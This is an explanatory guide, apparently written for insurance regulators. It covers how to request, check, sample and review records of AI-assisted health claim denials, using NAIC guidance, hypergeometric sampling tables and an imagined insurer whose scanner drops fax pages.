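NAIC recommends plain text files because almost any program can read them. It warns that Excel tends to corrupt dates, which could make a prompt payment look late, and that Excel 2003 can't hold more than 65,536 rows. The 2017 example is partly outdated. It specifies that the files come on a CD and allows 50 characters for the reason for a complaint, which is too short to usefully explain a denied claim.

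The department can enclose the request with the notice letter or send it to a technical contact the insurer names. The NAIC wants that person to attend every meeting before the examination, because misunderstandings about data are common and slow to fix. With 60 days' notice, a department could reasonably ask for the field definitions and 100 trial rows after two weeks and the full file by day 40. That would leave 20 days to find problems before the examiners arrive.

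### A request for AI decisions

Suppose the insurer in the imagined case handles 500,000 claims a year, and its model recommends denying 50,000 of them. The department could ask for one row per claim, including the claims the insurer paid, with these fields:

| Field | Example | What examiners can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | 2026-104417 | Missing or duplicate records |
| Times | Claim arrived 16 March, model scored it 18 March, letter sent 19 March | Late decisions, sudden jumps in denials |
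| Model and version | Claims model 4.2, settings of 2 March | Denials that rose with a new version |
| Inputs used | Claim form, 1 of 2 faxed pages | Information that never reached the model |
| Score | 0.74 | Close calls |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Changes in how strict the system is |
| Model output | Deny | What the model recommended before anyone reviewed it |
| Reason given | Missing documentation | One reason behind many denials |
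| Human reviewer | Employee 31 | Reviewers who never disagree with the model |
| Time spent | Opened 10:15:04, closed 10:15:24 | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the record |
| Override | No | How often employees reject a recommendation |
| Appeal | Filed 2 April | Denials that patients contested |
| Outcome | Paid 30 April | Denials the insurer reversed, and patients it may still owe |

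Small choices in how the request defines each field can change what the records show. If the department asks for minutes spent, a 20-second review may appear as 0 or 1, depending on how the insurer rounds. Opening and closing times are better, though a file can stay open while its reviewer is away. The original decision and the final outcome need separate fields, or a denial that the insurer later reversed will look like an ordinary payment.

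The inputs field could reveal the scanner that drops the second page of every fax. If the insurer reports how many pages arrived for each claim and how many reached the model, a simple program can find every affected claim in the file within seconds. The count of pages that arrived has to come from the fax line's log, because the scanning software has no record of the pages it dropped.

A version number alone is not enough to identify a system built on a language model, because the system may also include instructions, retrieved documents, memory, tools and permissions. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, made this point to state regulators in August, according to the meeting papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He cited UK AI Security Institute tests in which models performed 59 percent better on simulated cyberattacks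 with ten times the computing budget, without retraining. An insurer could similarly change how its claims system behaves without changing the model, so the version field should also cover the settings and instructions.

AI agents carry out several steps on their own, so their records need more than one row per claim. If an agent looks up the policy, requests a medical record and then denies the claim, examiners need a row for each step, all with the same decision identifier. Imsirovic told regulators that most insurers' agents were still in early pilots, so a department has time to ask for such logs before these systems make many decisions.

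NAIC cautions that audit software depends on the data a company chooses to capture. An insurer that never recorded its thresholds can't supply them. The department should still ask for the threshold field and have the insurer explain why it is empty, because an insurer that doesn't know its past thresholds can't reliably explain its past denials.

### What disappears with the logs

Firms often keep different parts of a decision file for different lengths of time. An insurer, for example, may keep the claim, letter and payment in its claims system for years but delete the technical logs, which hold the score, threshold, inputs and review times, after 90 days. If examiners requested a year of records on 31 December, only about a quarter of the decisions would still have complete logs. In a sample of 100 files, the examiners could check the review time for about 25, all from the last three months.

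Examiners could still find that a denial from March was wrong by comparing the medical record with the policy. But they couldn't tell whether the model misread the record, the scanner lost a page or an employee overruled a correct recommendation. The insurer needs to know the cause to fix the fault, and the department needs to know it to work out which other patients the fault affected.

Patients have the same problem. If they have 180 days to appeal, the logs disappear halfway through that period.

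A preservation order can prevent only further deletion, so a regulator would do better to set a minimum retention period in advance. At 500 bytes a row, the table of decisions for a year of this insurer's claims takes up 250 megabytes, which would fit on NAIC's CD. The full files are far larger, so it makes sense to request the table first and the full files only for the sample.

### Checking that nothing is missing

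A file can have every field filled in and still be missing thousands of decisions. NAIC recommends that the company send control totals, which are sums of several key fields, along with the data. Examiners calculate the same totals after loading the file, and any difference means something went wrong in between. NAIC also suggests comparing the file with the company's annual statements and the department's own records.

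The table shows how these checks could work for the imagined insurer, which sends 480,000 rows.

| Check | What examiners find | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Control totals | The rows and the total billed match the insurer's figures | The transfer lost nothing |
| Duplicates | 3,000 identifiers appear twice | The file covers 477,000 claims, not 480,000 |
| Annual statement | The insurer reported 500,000 claims | 23,000 claims are missing |
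| Gaps in time | No claims on ten working days in March, against a usual 2,000 a day | 20,000 of the missing claims are in an old system that the insurer replaced that month |
| Gaps in place | No claims from two counties | A contractor handles the other 3,000 |
| Complaints to the department | 6 of 120 complaints concern claims that aren't in the file | About what one would expect if 4.6 percent of claims are missing |

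The control totals match even though 23,000 claims are missing, because the insurer calculated its totals from the same incomplete file. Matching totals can show only that the department received what the insurer sent.

The annual statement is a better check, but the insurer compiles that too, perhaps from the same database. Small differences between the statement and the file can also have harmless causes. For example, a claim that arrived in December and closed in January may count towards one year in the statement and another in the file. Duplicates matter even when the total looks right, because a claim that appears twice is twice as likely to be sampled.

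The department's complaint records are valuable because they come from patients, not from the insurer. NAIC suggests matching them to the company's own complaint register by name or policy number, and examiners can match them to the claims file in the same way. If a share *m* of claims is missing at random and the department has *n* complaints, the chance that every complaint has a match, so that the check detects nothing, is

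(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With 120 complaints and 4.6 percent of claims missing, that chance is about 0.4 percent. With only 1 percent missing, it rises to 30 percent. An agency that has received two complaints can learn almost nothing this way. The formula assumes that the missing claims are as likely to cause complaints as the others. If the insurer left out a group of claims that nobody complained about, the check would not reveal the gap.

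Another idea worth borrowing is in NAIC's guidance on insurance agents, which tells examiners to compare the department's register of licensed agents with the insurer's list of everyone it paid commission to. Someone who earned commission but isn't on the register may have been selling insurance illegally. Payment records are useful for this because people notice when they don't get paid.

An insurer that pays a vendor for each claim its model scores has a similar record in the vendor's bills. If the vendor billed for 520,000 runs and the insurer handled 500,000 claims, the extra 20,000 runs may have been tests. They could also be claims that staff ran again after the model recommended paying them, which examiners would want to know about.

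### Who writes the list

A programmer at the insurer produces the file by writing a database query, a short set of instructions for picking out records. The department asked for "all denied claims", and the programmer has to decide what that means in a system with perhaps 40 status codes. The obvious choice is every claim whose current status is "denied".

A request for claims with the status "denied" leaves out denials that the insurer reversed on appeal, because their status is now "paid". These are the denials most likely to have been wrong. It also leaves out claims that the system closed as "incomplete" when a document seemed to be missing, which could include every claim whose second page the scanner dropped. Requests for treatment that the insurer refused in advance may be in another database.

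Suppose 10 percent of the 50,000 denials, or 5,000, were wrong, and the insurer coded 10,000 of the denials as incomplete, including 4,000 of the wrong ones. The programmer's list then contains 40,000 denials, including 1,000 wrong ones. Examiners who sample from it will estimate an error rate of around 2.5 percent. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10 percent. Everything else examiners calculate from the sample will have the same bias, including how much the insurer owes its patients.

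This can happen without the programmer intending it, and control totals wouldn't reveal it. Examiners can best guard against it by requesting all 500,000 claims and picking out the denials themselves. They should also ask for the text of the query and a count of claims under every status code. The count would make a code such as "closed, incomplete" with 10,000 claims hard to overlook.

Examiners can also work in the opposite direction, for example by taking 50 denial letters from the company that prints and posts them and looking for each one in the file. The NAIC suggests comparing a sample of paper files with the electronic records for a similar reason.

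### NAIC's questionnaire on AI

State regulators have recently put more work into asking insurers how they use and govern AI than into collecting AI decisions. In 2025 the NAIC proposed a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which it renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026. No state has to use it. *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, describing it as a way to understand what insurers are doing "and what controls are in place".

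The questionnaire has four parts, known as exhibits. In version 5.0, from August 2026, they cover the following:

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models it uses in each area of business, and an inventory of the models |
| B | How it governs AI, including who is responsible, how it tests systems and how it tracks complaints about them |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, such as its version, vendor, limitations and last test date |
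| D | The types of data its models use, from aerial images to voice analysis, and where each type comes from |

A department can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer hardly uses AI.

NAIC first planned to pilot its questionnaire in ten states from January 2026, according to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). The pilot began in March with twelve states, after California and Louisiana joined, and was due to run until the end of September. Some states used the questionnaire in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, and others sent it separately. Each state could change the questions. This helped identify questions that confused people, but it makes the answers hard to compare between states.

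Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily, and many objected to the work involved. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted regulators to drop Exhibit D, and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wanted insurers to state which areas used AI without counting the systems. Regulators kept the data questions and the counts, but they let an insurer offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A, refer to answers it has already given another state, and leave out systems below a threshold of financial importance.

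Some insurers also feared that the questions would become rules. One complained that asking whether its yearly assessment of its own risk and solvency covered AI implied that the assessment had to, when no law required this. Regulators added a statement that the questions about governance create no new requirements. They also stopped asking about "indirect" effects on consumers, a category that trade groups thought could include almost any software.

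Several commenters wanted to exclude generalised linear models, a standard statistical method that insurers use to estimate, for example, how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. Regulators kept these models in and gave them separate columns. Including them seems right, since these models can also discriminate unfairly.

The financial materiality threshold is more worrying. Version 5.0 defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. A model that wrongly denied 10,000 laboratory bills of $40 each would cost patients $400,000, too little to affect a large insurer's finances. A department that wants to protect patients should therefore set its own threshold based on how many people a model affects.

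The NAIC planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at its Fall National Meeting. It is not yet clear whether regulators adopted it there.

A department can use the questionnaire to plan an examination. It can learn from the answers, for example, that an insurer's claims model comes from a particular vendor and that the insurer installed the current version in March. It can then request the right fields and choose a review period that includes the change. PYMNTS reports that regulators also want each system's change history, which would help with this.

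But none of the four exhibits requires the insurer to hand over records of individual customer decisions, so the insurer with the faulty scanner could answer every question truthfully and still look well run. Insurers also decide for themselves which models count as high-risk in Exhibit C, although a regulator can check their choices against the inventory. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* points out that the supplement is not a certification or a rating.

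Imsirovic told regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He would want an insurer to show him a case where a person changed the result. A department with the override field could count every such case in the year, then read some of the files to see whether the employee was right.

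Other requests in late 2026 also focus on use and governance. California's insurance department is surveying insurers about how they use and oversee AI and what role vendors play, with answers due on 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

Connecticut may go further. In February 2024, the state's Insurance Department announced a bulletin telling insurers what information about AI its examiners might request (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). The state has now proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026). Regular testing would produce better evidence than a questionnaire, but tests on prepared claims could still miss a fault like the scanner's.

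### Models bought from vendors

Many insurers buy or rent their models, so several companies may hold the records requested in a data call. If the insurer runs a vendor's model on its own computers, it probably has most of the logs. If the vendor runs the model, the insurer may have only the claim it sent and the answer it received, while the vendor has the score, the threshold and the exact model version. An insurer that pays an outside administrator to handle claims may know little more than the result. The vendor may also rent a general-purpose model from a large AI developer, which keeps separate records for its own purposes.

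An insurance department often has no direct power over a software vendor, so it has to ask the insurer to obtain the vendor's records. Whether the insurer can get them depends largely on its contract with the vendor. One insurer told the NAIC that it might be unable to complete Exhibit D for systems licensed from vendors or used by outside claims administrators. Imsirovic also said that insurers can have trouble getting vendors to agree to grant testing rights or give notice of important updates.

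Version 5.0 includes new questions about how insurers oversee vendors' models and whether they can modify them. It has no question about whether examiners could get a vendor's logs. A department could add one and ask to see the relevant contract clause, so that it finds out about a missing clause before an examination begins.

The simplest solution is for the vendor to return the score, threshold and version with every recommendation, and for the insurer to store them with the claim. The examiners then need much less from the vendor, and the insurer still has the records if the vendor goes out of business or the insurer switches vendors. The insurer needs to arrange this when it signs the contract, because the vendor has less reason to agree later.

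Examiners may still want the vendor's logs when they suspect that the insurer has altered its records. The logs could also show that the vendor installed an update without telling the insurer, which might account for a jump in denials that neither the insurer nor the department can explain.

The fields in the data call describe what went into the model and what came out, and examiners can check them without the model's source code, even if a vendor objects that the model is a trade secret. NAIC tells examiners to treat a company's proprietary information as confidential and to encrypt confidential data.

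NAIC says the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not prevent state insurance departments from seeing an insurer's records, so medical privacy is not a good reason to refuse either. If an insurer claims a document is legally privileged, for example because its lawyers commissioned a test of the model, NAIC advises examiners to get that claim in writing and take it to the department's own lawyers.

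## Drawing a sample of decisions

Once examiners have a complete list of the insurer's decisions, they can choose which files to read. NAIC recommends starting with about a hundred random files and drawing a larger sample only if those contain too many errors. This method is good at detecting mistakes that affect a large share of customers, but it can easily miss a fault that affects a few hundred people out of 50,000. NAIC's *Overview of Market Regulation Oversight*, the contents list of a later edition of the handbook, has the same headings on sampling as the 2017 edition, so the method has probably changed little.

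### Defining the decision population

Examiners draw the sample from the decision population, which is all the decisions of a defined kind in a defined period. NAIC wants the definition to cover the period, the process under review and where the decisions come from. For the imagined insurer, the population might be every denial sent to a patient in the state in 2026.

This definition can determine whether a company passes. Suppose 5,000 of the insurer's 50,000 denials were wrong and all of its 450,000 payments were right. Its error rate is 10 percent among denials but only 1 percent among all claims. With the sample size NAIC recommends, it would almost certainly fail a test of its denials but pass a test of all its claims about 98 percent of the time. A department that wants to know how the insurer treats people whose claims it denies should therefore sample only denials.

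### Choosing files at random

In a simple random sample, every decision in the population has the same chance of selection. NAIC gives the example of an examiner who skips the files on the bottom shelf because they are hard to reach. If those files all belong to one employee, as they may, that employee's mistakes will never appear in the sample. With software, an examiner might similarly skip files that a vendor takes a week to export. Sampling from a list that the company has already narrowed down causes the same problem.

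Examiners sometimes take every hundredth or every thousandth file from a list, which is quick but can skew the sample if the list has a repeating pattern. The insurer's model recommends about 200 denials each working day. If examiners took every 200th file from a list of denials in date order, they might get the first denial of every morning, when the employee reviewing them was most alert. OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a manual from the federal regulator of national banks, avoids this by having examiners shuffle the list first.

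The manual also tells examiners to save their random numbers as a PDF immediately, because Excel generates new ones whenever somebody opens the spreadsheet. If the department keeps the numbers, the insurer can check later that nobody picked the files by hand.

### Reading the first 109 files

Examiners first draw a small acceptance sample to decide whether they need a larger one. They compare it with a tolerance level, the error rate that the sample must rule out with enough confidence. NAIC sets the tolerance level at 7 percent for claims and 10 percent for other practices, and the confidence level at 95 percent. A company whose error rate equals the tolerance level should therefore have at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

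For 50,000 claims, the NAIC tells examiners to read 109 files. The company passes if they find three errors or fewer, and four errors trigger a second sample.

These numbers come from the hypergeometric distribution. If *K* of the *N* files in a population are wrong and examiners draw *n* of them, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is

C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* files out of *a*. The formula counts the possible samples that contain exactly *k* errors and divides by the number of all possible samples. If 7 percent of the 50,000 claims are wrong, *K* is 3,500, and the results are:

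| Errors in 109 files | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 11.4% |

At a 7 percent error rate, a sample would contain between seven and eight errors on average. Three or fewer would turn up only 4.8 percent of the time, so examiners who find three can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 7 percent. Finding four would not be enough to rule out a 7 percent rate, because four or fewer would turn up 11.4 percent of the time.

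The population's size hardly affects how many files an examiner needs to sample. The NAIC uses 109 files for 10,000 claims too, and notes that a sample large enough for 50,000 files is also large enough for 50 million.

Examiners should calculate the probabilities themselves, because the 2017 table contains mistakes. For populations of 3,500 and 5,000 claims, it calls for a second sample after three errors, even though the probabilities printed beside those entries are below 5 percent. Some states always start with 50 or 100 files. With 50 files, only a sample with no errors can rule out an error rate of 7 percent.

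### Why four errors don't prove a violation

The same formula gives the chance that an insurer with 50,000 claims passes the first sample:

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 3% | 59% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.4% |

Passing is good evidence that an insurer's error rate is below the 7 percent tolerance level, because an insurer above that level rarely passes. Failing is much weaker evidence that the rate is above it, because an insurer with an error rate of 3 percent still fails 41 percent of the time. Four errors in 109 files is a rate of only 3.7 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent.

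The NAIC therefore tells regulators not to use the first sample to establish that a company's error rate is above 7 percent. This seems too strict when the sample contains many errors. If the true rate were 7 percent, examiners would find 13 or more errors only about 4 percent of the time, so 13 errors would be good evidence of a higher rate. Examiners would still need more files to estimate how many patients the insurer had wrongly refused.

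The OCC manual uses smaller first samples and allows no errors in them. For the same tolerance and confidence levels, an examiner reads 42 files instead of 109. But a company with a 3 percent error rate would fail this test about 72 percent of the time. NAIC generally advises against this approach because examiners would often have to draw the larger sample anyway.

### How large the second sample must be

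Examiners use the second sample to estimate the error rate, so its size depends on how precise they want to be. NAIC gives this approximate formula for the number of files:

*S* = *z*² × *N* × *P*(1 − *P*) ÷ (*E*² × *N* + *z*² × *P*(1 − *P*))

Here *N* is the population, *P* is a guess at the error rate, *E* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a population of 5,000 and a margin of 3 percentage points, examiners need about 200 files if the error rate is 5 percent, but 917 if it is 50 percent. NAIC calculated those figures with a more exact method; the formula gives 195 and 880. Examiners need more files at 50 percent because *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when half the files are wrong, and results then vary most from sample to sample.

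Examiners can take their guess of the error rate from the first sample. Suppose 11 of the imagined insurer's 109 files were wrong, or about 10 percent. For a margin of 3 points, examiners would need 382 files. If the second sample also showed 10 percent, the interval would run from 7 to 13 percent, and the insurer could argue that its true rate might be no higher than 7. For a margin of 2 points, they would need 850 files, and the interval would run from 8 to 12 percent, or between 4,000 and 6,000 patients wrongly refused. Examiners should therefore choose the margin with the legal threshold in mind before they draw the files.

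### The legal meaning of 7 percent

The figures of 7 and 10 percent also have a legal use. Many states penalise unfair claims handling only if a company does it often enough to indicate a "general business practice". NAIC encourages those states to presume such a practice when the error rate exceeds 7 percent for claims or 10 percent for other practices. It calls these benchmarks historical and does not explain why they are 7 and 10.

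NAIC warns readers not to confuse the legal benchmark with the statistical tolerance level. An insurer with four errors in 109 files fails the statistical test, but its measured error rate is well under the legal benchmark. Many other laws have no such benchmark because each breach is a separate violation, so an insurer that passes the first sample with three errors has still committed three violations under those laws.

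A few files can change the result of an examination. The California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) covers State Farm General's handling of claims from the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles County. Examiners read 220 files and cited 22 failures to answer a claimant within 15 days. State Farm accepted 14 of them, called them unintentional oversights by claim handlers, and denied that they amounted to a general business practice. If each failure was in a different file, the 22 failures are 10 percent of the sample, which is above NAIC's benchmark. Without the eight that State Farm did not accept, the rate is 6.4 percent, which is below the benchmark, though California need not use it.

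Insurers complain that states use the handbook, including this benchmark, inconsistently, according to Carlton Fields. In NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), a collection of industry comments, the American Council of Life Insurers adds that sampling methods can differ even between examinations in the same state.

### Faults that are too rare to find

The NAIC's method distinguishes systemic failures from incidental mistakes by how often they occur, so it can miss a mistake that a model repeats every time a rare situation comes up.

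Suppose the model misreads a billing code for home oxygen, and this causes 250 of the 50,000 denials. That is 0.5 percent, so each file that examiners draw has a 99.5 percent chance of being unaffected. The chance that all 109 are unaffected is

0.995¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.58

so examiners would miss the fault completely about 58 percent of the time. Even if they found a case, they would record one error in 109 files and pass the system, because the method allows three. If the insurer made no other mistakes, it would pass more than 99 percent of the time while wrongly refusing oxygen to 250 patients.

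To have a good chance of seeing at least one case, examiners need a much larger sample. The OCC manual gives the formula, where *C* is the confidence level and *p* is the share of affected files:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case when 0.5 percent of files are affected, examiners need a random sample of ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995), or about 598 files. The examiner who reads the affected file still has to recognise it as more than a one-off mistake.

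Examiners can review far fewer files if they know where to look. Suppose all 250 cases are among 1,000 denials for home oxygen. A quarter of those denials are affected, so the formula gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.75), which rounds up to 11 files. A single complaint about a home oxygen claim could be enough to lead examiners to that group.

Dividing the files into groups doesn't help much without such a clue. If examiners split the 50,000 denials into 50 groups of 1,000 and read 11 files from each, they would still read 550 files, hardly fewer than 598. They would do better to search the full table of decisions for groups that look odd, such as a billing code whose denial rate doubled in a month, and read files from those groups.

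### Sampling groups separately

In a stratified sample, examiners divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They can then read enough files from a small group to learn something about it. The California Department of Insurance did this with State Farm's wildfire claims:

| Group of claims | Claims in the group | Files read | Alleged violations | Violations per file |
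|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and ash | 2,900 | 70 | 134 | 1.9 |
| Closed | 5,336 | 70 | 71 | 1.0 |
| Open | 3,978 | 70 | 181 | 2.6 |
| Complaints made only to State Farm | 87 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

A file can contain several violations, so these figures are not error rates. But open claims had about two and a half times as many violations per file as closed ones, so examiners who read only closed claims would have got much too favourable an impression. Claims that customers had complained about were no worse than the closed ones, although ten such files are too few to establish much.

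Model version is probably the most important way to divide an AI decision system's files. Suppose the imagined insurer used a faulty version for ten working days and made 2,000 denials in that time, 600 of them wrong. A random sample of 109 files from the whole year would contain about four from those days, and perhaps one of the errors. If examiners instead read 100 files from the faulty version and 100 from the rest of the year, they might find 30 errors in the first group and 4 in the second.

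They can't simply add these up. The combined sample has 34 errors in 200 files, or 17 percent, but it contains far too many files from the faulty version. To estimate the rate for the year, examiners have to weight each group by its real size:

(2,000 × 30%) + (48,000 × 4%) = 2,520 wrong denials

That is about 5 percent of 50,000. The insurer would be below the legal benchmark for the year, even though one version was wrong about almost a third of the patients it denied.

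Examiners can also divide the files by outcome and draw separate samples of unappealed denials and of claims the insurer closed as incomplete.

Human overrides are too rare for an ordinary sample. If employees overrule 1 in 1,000 of a year's 50,000 recommendations, there are 50 overrides. A random sample of 109 recommendations would contain no overrides about 90 percent of the time, and a sample of denials would never contain any, because the insurer paid the overruled claims. Examiners can read all 50 instead. The OCC manual similarly suggests a separate sample of loans that a bank approved despite a credit score below its cutoff.

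Customer groups raise the same difficulty. If 2,500 of the denials went to patients who filed in Spanish, about five would appear in a sample of 109. To test that group against the 7 percent tolerance, examiners would need about 108 files from it alone, almost as many as for the whole population. Eight groups of that size would take more than 850 files, so examiners have to choose the few groups that matter most.

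Error rates from very small groups can also mislead. The American Council of Life Insurers points out that a 50 percent error rate may represent one mistake in two claims. Examiners can avoid this by reporting the counts along with the percentage. They can also read every file in a tiny group, which removes the sampling error, though two claims are still weak evidence of how the insurer will treat the next one.

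A first sample can suggest which group deserves a closer look. In one example from the OCC manual, examiners read 31 loans from three sources and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest source. Five loans are too few to calculate a rate from, so the manual suggests drawing a new sample from that source.

### Results don't carry over to another version

NAIC forbids examiners to extend results beyond the files they sampled from. If they sample an office in Chicago, they can't draw conclusions about one in Philadelphia. The same limit should apply to a new model version, which may have been trained on different data or use a different threshold. A sample of version 4.2's decisions therefore can't establish the error rate of version 4.3. The OCC manual applies the same principle when a bank has changed its controls, and examiners sample only from the six months since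 the change.

Some insurers may change their settings every week, and sampling 109 files from each of 52 versions would require 5,668 files. Examiners could instead treat the year as one population and estimate its average error rate. That would give a valid estimate of how many people the insurer wrongly refused that year, but it wouldn't give the error rate of any one version, including the one in use when the examiners leave.

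### Whether 7 percent is too lax for software

A tolerance of 7 percent allows more harm as the number of decisions grows. An insurer with an error rate just under 7 percent could wrongly refuse almost 3,500 people if it issued 50,000 denials, and almost 350,000 if it issued 5 million. Examiners would read only 109 files in either case.

Bank regulators already set a stricter error limit for lenders with large volumes of mortgage applications. FFIEC (2017), the council that coordinates US bank examination agencies, sets out how to check whether lenders have recorded these applications accurately. For lenders with 501 to 100,000 records, examiners read up to 79 files, and the lender must correct a field throughout its records if they find four errors in it, or 5.1 percent. Above 100,000 records, examiners read up to 159 files and the limit is still four errors, or 2.5 percent. The OCC manual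 likewise recommends a lower tolerance where errors could do customers more harm, and includes levels down to 1 percent.

Software errors may also be cheaper to prevent. An insurer has to train or replace many people to halve its clerks' errors, while an engineer may be able to correct a misread billing code for everybody with one fix.

But there are good arguments for keeping the 7 percent. A patient loses as much from a clerk's mistake as from a model's. If 6 percent of clerks' denials are wrong and only 3 percent of a model's are, a 2 percent limit for software alone would penalise the insurer for using the better system. At 50,000 denials a year, returning to clerks would satisfy the regulator but wrongly deny 1,500 more claims. An insurer with a thousand clerks can also make millions of decisions, so volume is a better reason for a strict limit than the use of software.

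Very low tolerances are also hard to test. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent by the OCC's method, examiners have to read 299 files and find no errors. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions would fail this test about a quarter of the time. If examiners mistook 1 correct decision in 100 for an error, even a perfect system would fail 95 percent of the time. Regulators elsewhere accept error rates far above 7 percent. CAR's *Commercial Claims Performance Standards* (2026), which govern audits of commercial vehicle insurers in Massachusetts, penalize an insurer only when its compliance falls below 80 percent on claims it has passed to a shared pool.

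The most sensible compromise is probably to keep the legal benchmark but use a lower statistical tolerance for companies that make very many decisions, whether with clerks or software. The NAIC already lets examiners draw larger first samples where customers could suffer serious harm, if they explain why.

A lower tolerance would still not catch the 250 oxygen patients, so repeatable faults need a separate rule. Insurance departments could copy the FFIEC's, under which examiners may require a lender to fix the cause of any error that could happen again, even when the number of errors is below every threshold. Under such a rule, one misread billing code in 109 files would be enough to make the insurer repair its model.

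## Reading the sampled files and acting on the errors

For each sampled file, the examiner works out what the insurer knew at the time, compares the decision with the policy and the law, and looks for the cause of any error.

### Reading one denied claim

Suppose the sample includes claim 2026-104417, the example from the data call. A doctor faxed a two-page medical record on 16 March. On 18 March the model scored the claim 0.74, above its threshold of 0.70, and recommended denial. Employee 31 had the file open for 20 seconds and agreed. The insurer wrote to the patient on 19 March, saying that documentation was missing. The patient appealed on 2 April, and the insurer paid on 30 April.

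The examiner first checks whether the model had the right information. The insurer's file contains one page, but the doctor's copy has a second page showing that the treatment was necessary. An examiner who read only the insurer's file would conclude that the denial was correct.

Sometimes the insurer has the document and overlooks it. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a file review by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, describes one such case. An insurer refused to approve Botox for a patient's incontinence on the grounds that it had no information about earlier use, even though it had already received those records.

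The examiner then compares the decision with the policy. Here the policy lets the insurer refuse a claim that lacks proof the treatment was necessary. That rule is sound, but the insurer applied it to an incomplete record. In other files the rule itself is wrong. One insurer in the watchdog's review refused a 76-year-old a walker because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rules on walkers contain no such limit. Software could apply a rule like that to thousands of people without malfunctioning.

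Examiners could find the walker rule by reading the written rules, but not the lost page. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published an audit of how its insurance arm develops the medical criteria it uses to approve or deny care. The audit found few faults. But it did not examine how the company applies those criteria to the more than 48 million people in its plans, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

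The letter should give the real reason for the denial. "Missing documentation" did drive the model's score in this case, but that wording sent the patient looking for a page the insurer had already received. If the score had depended mainly on the cost of the treatment, the letter would have been more seriously misleading. The examiner can't tell from the score and threshold which input mattered, and so may have to run the claim through the model again with one input changed.

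A twenty-second human review may be adequate, because an employee can quickly see that a record is incomplete. But if the surviving page is marked "1 of 2", anyone who read it should have asked where the other page was. The examiner can then check how Employee 31 handled similar files.

The insurer answered in three days, so it easily met its deadline. *Top 10 Reasons P/C Insurers Run Afoul of Regulators’ Market Conduct Exams* (Sams, 2020) lists missed deadlines as regulators' most common criticism of property and casualty insurers in 2019. Software should rarely miss a deadline, so examiners who spend most of their time checking dates may conclude that a model is a great improvement on the clerks it replaced, even if it gets more claims wrong.

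Finally, the examiner reads the appeal. The patient got the money 45 days after the claim arrived, but nobody at the insurer noted why the page had been missing, so nobody repaired the scanner. The examiner should still record an error.

### Deciding the claim again

An examiner can count the pages in a file but needs a doctor to judge whether a treatment was necessary. A doctor who knows what the insurer decided may be inclined to agree with the decision or to look for faults in it. In a blind re-decision, a qualified reviewer sees the evidence and the policy but not the score, recommendation, reason or outcome, and decides the claim as if it were new. The reviewer will soon guess the outcome if every file is a denial, so examiners should include some claims that the insurer paid.

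It helps to have the reviewer decide twice, first seeing only what the model received and then the complete record. The model received only the first page of claim 2026-104417 and denied it. If the reviewer would also deny the claim on that page but pay it after reading both pages, the fault arose before the claim reached the model. If the reviewer would pay it on the first page alone, the model or its rules are at fault.

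Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 10 percent of an insurer's denials are wrong. Each reviewer recognises 90 percent of the wrong denials but also mistakes 5 percent of the correct ones for errors. The measured error rate then depends on how examiners combine the reviewers' opinions:

| Method | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 13.5% |
| Two reviewers, counting only errors that both find | 8.3% |
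| Two reviewers, and a third decides when they disagree | 10.4% |

The third method is the most accurate and takes little more work than the second, because the third reviewer would read only the files on which the first two disagree, roughly 11 of 109. This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. They should therefore record their decisions before discussing a file, because the most confident doctor may otherwise sway the others.

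A third doctor can't settle a disagreement about the rule itself. In one of the watchdog's cases, an insurer refused a chest scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Three doctors agreed that the patient needed the scan to rule out an aneurysm. Under Medicare's policy on these scans, there is no general rule that other tests must come first. But Medicare officials said that insurers may add their own criteria if these are based on evidence and don't contradict Medicare's. The watchdog could not tell whether officials would allow the refusal. Examiners should report such cases separately and ask whoever wrote the rule to clarify it.

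### The review of Medicare Advantage denials

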